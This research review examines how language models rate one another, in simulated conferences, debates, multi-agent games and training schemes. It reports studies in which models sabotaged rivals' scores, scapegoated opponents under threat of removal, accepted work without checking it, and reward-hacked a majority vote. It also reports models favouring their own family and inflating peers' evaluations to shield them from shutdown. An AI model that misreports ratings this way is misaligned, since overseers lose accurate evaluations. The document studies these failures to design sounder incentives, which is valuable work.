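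In another experiment, a name alone changed how some models treated others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed how five models treated other models in seven simulated settings, most of them workplaces. They measured, for example, whether a model comforted a struggling colleague or gave up its place in a queue for shared computers. Averaged across the settings, the rate of such behaviour differed by up to 13 percentage points between a model's own family and others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own families better, while Grok 4.3 treated its own worse.

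In one setting, Claude could share resources with another model, and the researchers switched the models' labels. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude, and 15% of the time with another copy of Claude labeled as GPT. The label clearly affected how often Claude shared, but the other model's actual identity had no clear effect.

Claude's explanations seldom mentioned the label. When the other model had a Claude label, Claude usually justified sharing as efficient, and when the label named another family, it usually justified keeping the resources by saying it needed to focus on its own task. An organiser who asks a judge to explain its scores might therefore not learn of such a bias, but switching the labels would expose it.

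None of this involved ratings, so a label that makes Claude more generous with resources may not make it more generous with scores. Claude's preference for its own family was also close to zero in two of the seven settings, and in a third it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Cassel and colleagues also cite research in which models inflated other models' evaluations to protect them from shutdown.

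### When the judge can read the discussion

Models that work on a task together often read each other's answers, which can change both what a model answers and how a judge rates that answer. Guerra and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the two effects separately.

A model answered a question alone, then read the views of six invented people and answered again. When all six gave the same wrong answer to a question about a common misconception, the average estimated probability that the model's new answer supported the error was 33%. It was 14% when the model answered a second time without reading any views, and 9% when all six people were right.

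The four small models then judged the same final answer twice, once with the six views visible and once without. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the same for the questions about misconceptions. Because the answer did not change, any systematic difference between the two ratings had to come from the judge.

On the questions about misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings after reading six correct views and lower ratings after reading six wrong ones. Of the other five judges, four did the reverse and one hardly changed. An organiser who looked only at the average of all six might conclude that the discussion had no effect.

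It is not clear why the judges differed. One judge might find an answer more credible when the other six people are well informed, while another might find the same answer more impressive beside six bad answers. The analysis can't distinguish such explanations because it doesn't consider whether the answer agreed with those of the other six people.

These judges read other people's answers, not their scores. A judge who sees a score learns directly what someone else concluded, so scores could have a stronger influence, but the experiment does not test this. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate each answer before reading the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. The organiser of a peer mechanism could likewise reveal scores only after every judge has submitted its own.

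### Reviewers who know the honest score

In the experiments so far, the judges gained nothing by giving a low score. Li and colleagues, who also built a numerical model of how collusion rings affect a conference, gave reviewers a reason to score low in 90 simulated conferences run with language models. In each conference, fifty agents controlled by the same model wrote and reviewed papers for ten rounds and tried to get their own papers accepted. The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in some conferences and Qwen3.7-Flash in the others. Where the rules allowed collusion, the researchers usually placed ten of the agents in two rings of five.

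The prompt gave each reviewer the honest score for the paper under review. The reviewer could report that score, report a rival's paper as two levels lower, or give an ally's paper the top score. Any false report had a 1% chance of being audited, after which the reviewer could not submit papers for two rounds. Because the reviewer knew the honest score, reporting a lower one was a deliberate choice, not a failure to recognise good work. The prompt also didn't include other reviewers' scores, which could have influenced the report.

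| Share of chances to sabotage that reviewers took | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences without collusion | 12–20% | 10–14% |
| Conferences with rings: reviewers outside them | 12–20% | 11–13% |
| Conferences with rings: members | 75–80% | 30–32% |
| The same, but members count only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

The ranges cover two rules, one that gave every author the same submission limit and one that gave authors with higher past scores a higher limit. The last row comes only from conferences with equal limits.

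Most reviewers outside the rings told the truth most of the time, even though a lie was unlikely to trigger an audit. Ring members lied far more often, especially with DeepSeek. One reason is that the prompt told them to maximise acceptances for the whole ring, so pushing out a rival could help any of five authors instead of one.

To test whether this joint goal explained the difference, Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. Members then had no more reason to sabotage than anyone else, but they still did so more often. The gap between members and outsiders remained at 44% of its original size with DeepSeek and 71% with Qwen. A numerical agent that calculated its best option under the same goal sabotaged 14% of the time inside a ring and 17% outside.

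Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a bias towards one's own group, which other researchers have found in language models. Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which still told members that they belonged to an "informal alliance" and listed their allies' papers. A model may take this as a cue to play a loyal conspirator. Tests of other wordings, which Li and colleagues leave to future work, could help to separate the two explanations.

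Ring members also gave allies the top score in about 95% of the reviews where they could, even when only their own papers counted. An ally may return the favour in a later round, which could explain the high scores but not why ring members marked down outsiders so often.

Some of Qwen's choices may reflect confusion. In at least half of their decisions as authors, Qwen agents asked for more than their budget or submission limit allowed. They also fabricated more than half of their papers, while DeepSeek agents fabricated fewer than 1% of theirs. Ring membership increased sabotage in both models despite these differences, which makes the finding more convincing, but two models are still a small sample.

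The sabotage did not make the accepted papers worse, as the numerical model had predicted. In DeepSeek conferences without rings, the total value of accepted papers was 8% higher under equal limits than when reviewers had to be honest, and 15% higher under the other rule. Authors in these conferences passed up fewer chances to submit, which may have given reviewers more good papers to choose from. A high rate of false reports therefore does not always mean a bad selection, though individual authors lose places they deserved.

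### Debates in which the loser must leave

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debated in a group while working on hard factual questions, research proposals or persuasive essays. In the competitive version, the models were told in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform".

Another language model scored each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated self-praise and attacks on others. The table gives the average of the four scores, and a higher average means worse conduct.

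| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat, with an outside judge | Threat, with votes by peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | Not reported |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The threat had the largest effect on the two tasks without a right answer. It also made the work worse. In the essays, the average score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26, where 1 means every claim was true. The models' contributions drifted off topic in 81% of cases, up from 15%. On the factual questions, the share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 24% to 20%.

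The outside judge, another model, scored the proposals and offered advice after every round. It improved conduct in all three tasks and raised the factual accuracy of the essays to 0.36. But with the judge, only 10% of answers to the factual questions were correct, half as many as under the threat alone. Ma and colleagues suggest the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions require. A second kind of judge, which praised one model whatever it wrote, made the debaters more likely to flatter.

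When peers judged each other, every model named the proposal it considered worst, and the model with the most votes left the debate. Conduct improved about as much as with the outside judge, but the models voted more in their own interest as the debate went on. Ma and colleagues measured "scapegoating", or deliberately giving an opponent a bad evaluation to protect oneself. In the essay debates, the scapegoating score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, and in the research debates it rose from 0.04 to 0.48.

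This resembles sabotage, but the evidence is indirect. A language model identified scapegoating from the text of the votes. A debater can talk about survival even when it votes against a proposal that really is the worst. As models leave, the rest have fewer opponents, so their votes are more likely to fall on a direct rival whatever their motives.

Ma and colleagues take the votes as a sign that peer review worked, because the models that survived longest also ranked higher on a public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4, for example, was the first to leave in every debate about research proposals. But a leaderboard ranks models across many tasks, so it can't show whether the model that left had written the worst proposal in that debate. The experiment measures how models behave when they argue under threat, and the accuracy of their ratings would need a separate test.

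### When the stakes are only words

The models responded to written descriptions of a competition, so no debater actually lost its place on a platform and no agent had a career to protect. Such experiments can show that a model can identify how a false report would help it and will make one when the prompt presents the option. They can also show what makes false reports more likely, as the comparison between ring members and outsiders did.

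These experiments are a poor guide to how often a trained model would misreport. They may overstate the rate, because a model may treat the prompt as a game and play the role it describes. Li and colleagues' prompt listed the lower score among the reports reviewers could give, so the reviewers did not have to think of sabotage themselves. The experiments may also understate the rate, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts that Cassel and colleagues examined mentioned such a suspicion, but a model may act on a suspicion it does not write down.

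Training can also produce strategic ratings even if the model is never told the stakes. Suppose a model rates its rivals' answers during training and earns reward whenever its own answer comes first. If rating rivals lower brings more reward, training makes the model more likely to do so, whether or not it ever writes about winning. A model that rated honestly in every prompted experiment could still learn to rate strategically.

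A better test of prompted misreporting would resemble the envelope experiment. Models would rate answers that the researchers could check against a key, and a random half of the judges would read that their ratings affected their own chance of winning. If those judges gave rivals lower scores than the other judges did for equally good answers, the described stake would be the likely reason. Margalit and colleagues had answer keys but no stakes, while Ma and colleagues described stakes but did not check the votes against a key. Li and colleagues knew whether each report was honest, but only because they had told the reviewer the right score. Researchers have to let a model's ratings affect its training to find out how real stakes change those ratings.

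## Using models' ratings of each other in training and deployment

Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. The reward can come from other models' ratings. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which several models score one another's answers on five qualities, including correctness and coherence, and the average of the peers' scores becomes the reward.

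People who compete for a bonus sometimes mark each other down, so models in such a system might learn to do the same. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A model's ratings of other models affect its own reward.
2. Training strengthens whatever raises that reward, including the way the model rates.
3. Misreporting raises the reward.
4. The developer cannot check the quality of the answers directly.

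The argument doesn't depend on a model wanting anything or knowing that it is competing. But each premise is false for some systems, and a developer can often choose a design that makes one of them false.

### When the argument fails

A model's ratings can affect its own reward only if it is both a rater and a contestant. A judge with no answers in the contest has no rivals to mark down. When contestants rate each other, an impartial rule prevents a model's ratings from affecting its own reward.

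Training changes how a model rates only if it updates the model that does the rating. *EvoLM* (2026) trains one model to answer questions and another to write marking criteria, but keeps the judge that applies the criteria fixed. That judge may be biased, but training can't teach it to exploit its position. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) takes the main reward for an answer from a judge that is trained alongside the model it judges.

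Even with frozen raters, a developer can select for harsh ones by accident. Suppose ten models rate each other, and the developer builds the next generation from whichever scores highest relative to the rest. A model that happens to mark rivals down is more likely to be chosen, even though it was never rewarded in training for doing so.

Developers can check some answers without using a model, for example by running a program or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. They have most reason to use peer ratings where they lack such checks, as with essays and research plans. False ratings therefore tend to be hardest to spot in the systems that rely on peer ratings.

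Whether misreporting pays depends on how the developer turns ratings into rewards.

### Four models that rate each other

Suppose four models write equally good answers and honestly rate each other 7 out of 10. Each model's reward is the average score from its three peers minus the average for the whole group, so every reward here is zero.

One model now lowers all three rivals to 4. Each rival receives two 7s and a 4, which average 6, while the model that lied still averages 7. The group mean falls to (7 + 6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 4 = 6.25. The liar's reward rises to 0.75 and each rival's falls to −0.25, although nobody rated themselves. With any number of models, the gain is:

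> **Gain from marking down every rival = points taken off each rival ÷ number of models**

With twelve models, the gain would fall to 0.25 but not disappear. The other models have the same incentive. If all four rate their rivals 4, the rewards return to zero, and a model that went back to honest ratings would lose 0.75. The gain also grows with the size of the lie, so each model maximizes its reward by giving every rival the lowest rating on the scale, and once they all do this, the ratings carry no information.

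The developer can remove the gain from lying by calculating each model's baseline without that model's own reports. The other models' ratings of the liar's rivals average 7, so the liar's baseline stays at 7 and its reward stays at zero. This makes the rule impartial, though the false ratings still lower the rivals' rewards.

In its usual form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, avoids the problem. It compares several answers by the same model to the same question, so the model's ratings of its rivals don't enter the baseline. The problem arises if a developer puts different models' answers into one group. GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. In the four-model example, a tiny lie would therefore earn as much as a large one. The liar's reward would be 1.73 whether it took a tenth of a point or three points off each rival.

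### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

A developer can also avoid asking contestants for ratings. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction so that a separate model works out the scores from the contestants' answers:

1. Several models, the participants, answer a question. One of them is the source and another is the target.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is from the question alone.
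3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns points if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict, and loses points if it made it harder.

> **Source's score = log(probability of the target's answer after reading the source) − log(probability before)**

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and their scores from all rounds determine their ranking. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. The method relies on the idea that someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't is less able to predict the right answer.

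Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models hold the same beliefs about how the answers relate to each other, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. They also prove that honesty is close to an equilibrium among models with different beliefs if there are enough participants and experts, though the number required can be very large. Suppose a question has four possible answers and beliefs vary moderately, with the theorem's two measures of variation adding up to 2. To be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 points by lying, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

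The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, as participants and a model with 135 million parameters as the expert. One participant had instructions to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure results. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

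This second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than using direct quality ratings from the same tiny model or from a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, the method had little effect on models that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that it can repair damage from such training, but not that it makes a normal model more truthful.

The researchers also prepared all the pairs before training, so the model could not try out answers and learn what the expert rewards. Longer training that kept scoring new answers would be a harder test. The proof also treats the score as the payoff, while the training used only which answers scored highest and lowest. Each participant's answer is also used to score its rivals, so when only rank matters, a model might gain from an answer that nobody can predict, if that hurt its rivals' scores more than its own.

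Small experts also did well when the researchers used the scores to evaluate models. One test measured the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
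| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can predict the target's answer unaided, so the source's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert relies on the source, so helpful and misleading answers differ more in their effect.

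In tests with honest and deceptive models, direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

But a smaller expert isn't always better. In another comparison, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models took part. The share was highest when the expert had 7 billion parameters and the participants had 1.5 billion. A developer would have to test possible experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

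The method also did much better in some subjects than others. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical topics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious limit because developers most need a substitute for ground truth in subjects without clear answers.

With an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. Deception worked less well with a smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The proofs cover only a model that deceives alone, so their guarantees don't extend to groups.

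### Rewarding agreement

Rewarding answers that agree with other answers takes fewer resources. In the simplest version, one model answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a failure of this method in which a model training on science questions learned to give "0" as its final answer regardless of the question. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and earned the full reward.

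This is an uninformative equilibrium that a model reached through training. A model can also become more certain of its mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small model on competition mathematics, where its majority answers were nearly all wrong. As training went on, its answers grew more uniform and its accuracy fell to zero.

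Some majority-vote training works, and researchers are still trying to work out why. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in rewards based on majority votes push training in a common direction. If not, the errors may largely cancel out over many questions.

Rewarding a model for matching a different model's majority answer makes it harder for the model to reinforce its own mistakes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which two models each answer a question 12 times. Each answer earns a reward if it matches the other model's most common answer. A model's answers don't affect the standard for its own reward in that round, so it has nothing to gain by misleading the other model.

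Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer. Training leads both models to the right answer if their chances of being right add up to more than 100%, and to the wrong one if they add up to less. A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore correct one that is right 20% of the time. But a model that is right 60% of the time would be misled by a partner that is right 30% of the time, although it would have learned the right answer from its own majority answer.

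In experiments with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the best version of the method raised average accuracy across seven tests by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. This slightly exceeded the gains from training with the correct answers. The method worked best when the partners made different mistakes. By the end of training, partners from the same model family agreed on 80% of questions and partners from different families on 68%. Agreement fell to 60% when one partner also received reworded questions. Lower agreement went with larger gains, so a developer who treated high agreement as a sign of success would have chosen a weaker version.

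*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards answers to which a separate model assigns high probability, instead of rewarding a match. This improved small models, but longer training might teach a model to imitate the other model's style instead of answering correctly.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward judges for how informative their reports are about each other's reports. The judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the system sorts each pair of judges' reports into a two-by-two table. Suppose two judges both say "correct" for four answers, both say "incorrect" for four, and disagree once in each direction. The system multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, which gives 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. It does the same for a second batch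 of answers and multiplies the two results, so two such batches give a reward of 15 × 15 = 225.

A judge who always says "correct" earns nothing, because one row of the table is then empty. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, honesty does at least as well as any other strategy. However, a judge who reverses every verdict earns as much as an honest one, because each batch gives −15 and the two minus signs cancel. They keep the judges' behaviour close to a truthful starting point, which should prevent this reversal. Their system adjusts how the judges report without retraining the underlying models, so its accuracy gains of over 10% don't show how the payments would work as a reward in full training.

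### Approving work without checking it

Models can also earn rewards by being too generous. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents, both copies of the same model, work together for ten rounds. In each round, both complete a task, exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. A rule allows them to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. The logs are usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, but the agents can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must reject the work.

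After each round, the agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matched the true quality of the work. If the other agent is correct with probability *p*, the expected rewards for a verdict without the log are:

> **Accept: 10p**
> **Reject: 10(1 − p)**

Accepting blindly therefore earns more points whenever *p* is above one half. The agents in the study solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule learned after most rounds that its verdict had been "wrong". Agents recorded this in private notes, decided that the rule was too strict and started accepting.

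Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log, but the agents didn't have to agree on anything. The experiment shows that accurate feedback can teach models to report something they haven't verified. It isn't evidence of sabotage, because the agents were partners rather than rivals. They learned this behavior from memory while their parameters stayed fixed, so freezing a rater's parameters may not prevent it if the rater can see how its past reports turned out.

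A fixed penalty for accepting bad work doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty for accepting incorrect work. Rejecting without evidence pays more only if:

> **Extra penalty > (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)**

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points when *p* is 0.87 and 196 points when *p* is 0.99. As the agents improve, a penalty that used to work becomes too small. Luo and colleagues therefore based the training reward on whether the evidence had arrived:

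| Evidence received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, incorrect work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, a reviewer now does better by rejecting the work, whatever the value of *p*. When the log can get through, the reviewer can earn more by obtaining it and judging the work correctly than by rejecting everything. A simple program checks whether the log's text appears in the messages, so no model has to judge the evidence.

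Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 192 six-round games, then tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. Each agent still received the game's original feedback.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Incorrect work rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |
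| Work accepted once the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows cover games in which the log was too long to send. The other rows include games in which agents could send it. Ten untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of GPT-5.6, accepted without the log in 14 to 85% of rounds. With untrained partners, too, the trained agents rarely accepted without the log (8.5% of verdicts).

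The training had to reward agents for their own tasks as well as their reviews. After four updates, a version that trained only the reviewing steps solved 80.8% of its tasks, while the full method solved 86.7%. Training one part of a model's behaviour can therefore change another, so a developer who rewards only a model's answers can't assume that its ratings will stay the same.

The result depends on evidence that software can check. A developer could require tests before a reviewer approves code, but no such check can confirm that a reviewer has understood an essay. Agents might also fake the evidence unless it reaches the reviewer through a channel they can't alter. When the log couldn't reach the reviewer, reviewers who followed the rule rejected much correct work. The training makes reviewers obey a rule, so its value depends on whether the rule is practical.

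### Remedies that work differently for models

Rewarding people for honesty can be expensive, but in training a developer can double the reward without spending any money. The developer still has to balance this reward against the rewards for other behaviour. Luo and colleagues warn that a very large penalty lets a few rare events dominate training.

Just assuring raters that honesty is in their interest, as in Amravati, works less well for models than for people. Training reinforces whatever the formula actually rewards, so if a flaw in the formula rewards false reports, a model can learn to make them over thousands of rounds. People also avoid blatant lies even when nobody will catch them, as the students in the envelope experiment mostly did. A developer can't count on a similar reluctance surviving in a model that gets a higher reward for giving its rivals the lowest score.

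Removing names from answers doesn't make the judges neutral. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the bias. Hiding names may still reduce favouritism based on the names themselves.

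Impartial rules are easier to apply to models than to human reviewers. Software can assign answers at random and exclude a model's reports from its own baseline, and no reviewer needs to bid for work.

Unlike a person, a model can rate the same answers again with no memory of the first attempt, so a developer can compare its ratings with and without a stake in the result. A single changed verdict is weak evidence that the stake had an effect, because *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of comparisons between two closely matched models changed when researchers repeated the test. The developer should run the version without a stake at least twice to learn how much the ratings normally vary.

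This comparison may reveal leniency as well as sabotage. In *Context Over Content* (2026), judges became more lenient after reading that low scores would have serious consequences for the model they were rating. The share of responses they classified as unsafe fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points on average, and from 33.1% to 23.3% in the most affected case. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

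Removing any mention of the reward from the prompt won't reveal a habit learned in training, because the model may rate rivals harshly either way. A better test would have a copy saved before the model trained on peer ratings rate the same answers. If the later version were harsher than that copy towards rivals' answers but not towards outsiders', training would be a likely cause.

### Errors that models share

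Peer prediction works best when assessors form their opinions separately. Models often learn from similar data by similar methods, so they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

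> **Effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)**

The nine model judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise this figure above about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

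The correlation between models varies across studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while figures for human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar mistakes.

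A majority vote can also fail when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

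Results also vary by subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had different models solve problems separately and chose the most common answer. On one set of 30 competition problems, this answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the majority answer among one model's own attempts. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of those problems, but they did on 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

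A peer prediction formula can't distinguish knowledge that models share from a shared mistake. Suppose two judges call every long answer "good" and every short one "bad", half of all answers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. They always match on the same answer and match half the time on unrelated answers. The Dasgupta–Ghosh formula subtracts the rate of matching on unrelated answers, so each judge earns, on average, half the reward for a match. A third judge who correctly identifies which half of the answers are correct matches them equally often on the same answer and on unrelated ones, and so earns nothing on average.

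With people, the formula is meant to make assessors report what they already believe, but training a model can change the judgement itself. The third judge earns more reward as it learns to favour long answers, until all three judges share the error. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to use models from different families, though even these share many errors.

### Choosing a model to deploy

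Choosing one model to release takes far fewer decisions than training does, so the developer can use human experts, tests with known answers, and judges that are not among the candidates. The candidates also can't learn from the result of a single choice. But a few false or biased ratings can decide a close contest for release, whereas training averages over many ratings. With four candidates rating each other, for example, each one supplies a third of every rival's score.

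Competing models may give rivals lower ratings merely because a prompt provides a reason to, as the model reviewers that Li and colleagues tested sometimes did. A company might also prefer judges that favour its own products.

Honest judges can still produce very different rankings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, on which people had already voted. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between each judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Tau is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order, and equals 1 when they agree on every pair.

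A developer can try to catch such errors by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 of them. Requiring these two judges to agree changed nothing, because they made the same mistake on the remaining pair. Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and agreed with people on only seven. When a second judge had to confirm Luna's conclusions, it confirmed eight, of which seven were right, but the other 15 pairs had no answer.

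Without human votes, the developer wouldn't know which of these situations applied. Human votes are not ground truth either, since people may prefer an attractive answer to a correct one. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, when all twelve model judges chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

A judge's maker also does not reliably predict which systems the judge will favour. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than human voters did, while Haiku rated its own company's systems lower. Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. Excluding judges made by the candidates' companies would therefore remove only some of the bias.

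Small differences between candidates deserve particular caution. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeating the same test on the two closely matched models moved the overall result by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and changing the judge moved it by up to four. If two candidates are two points apart, more ratings from the same judge may make the result look more certain without showing which is better. The developer would learn more by having experts check the answers the judges disagree on and a random sample of those they agree on.
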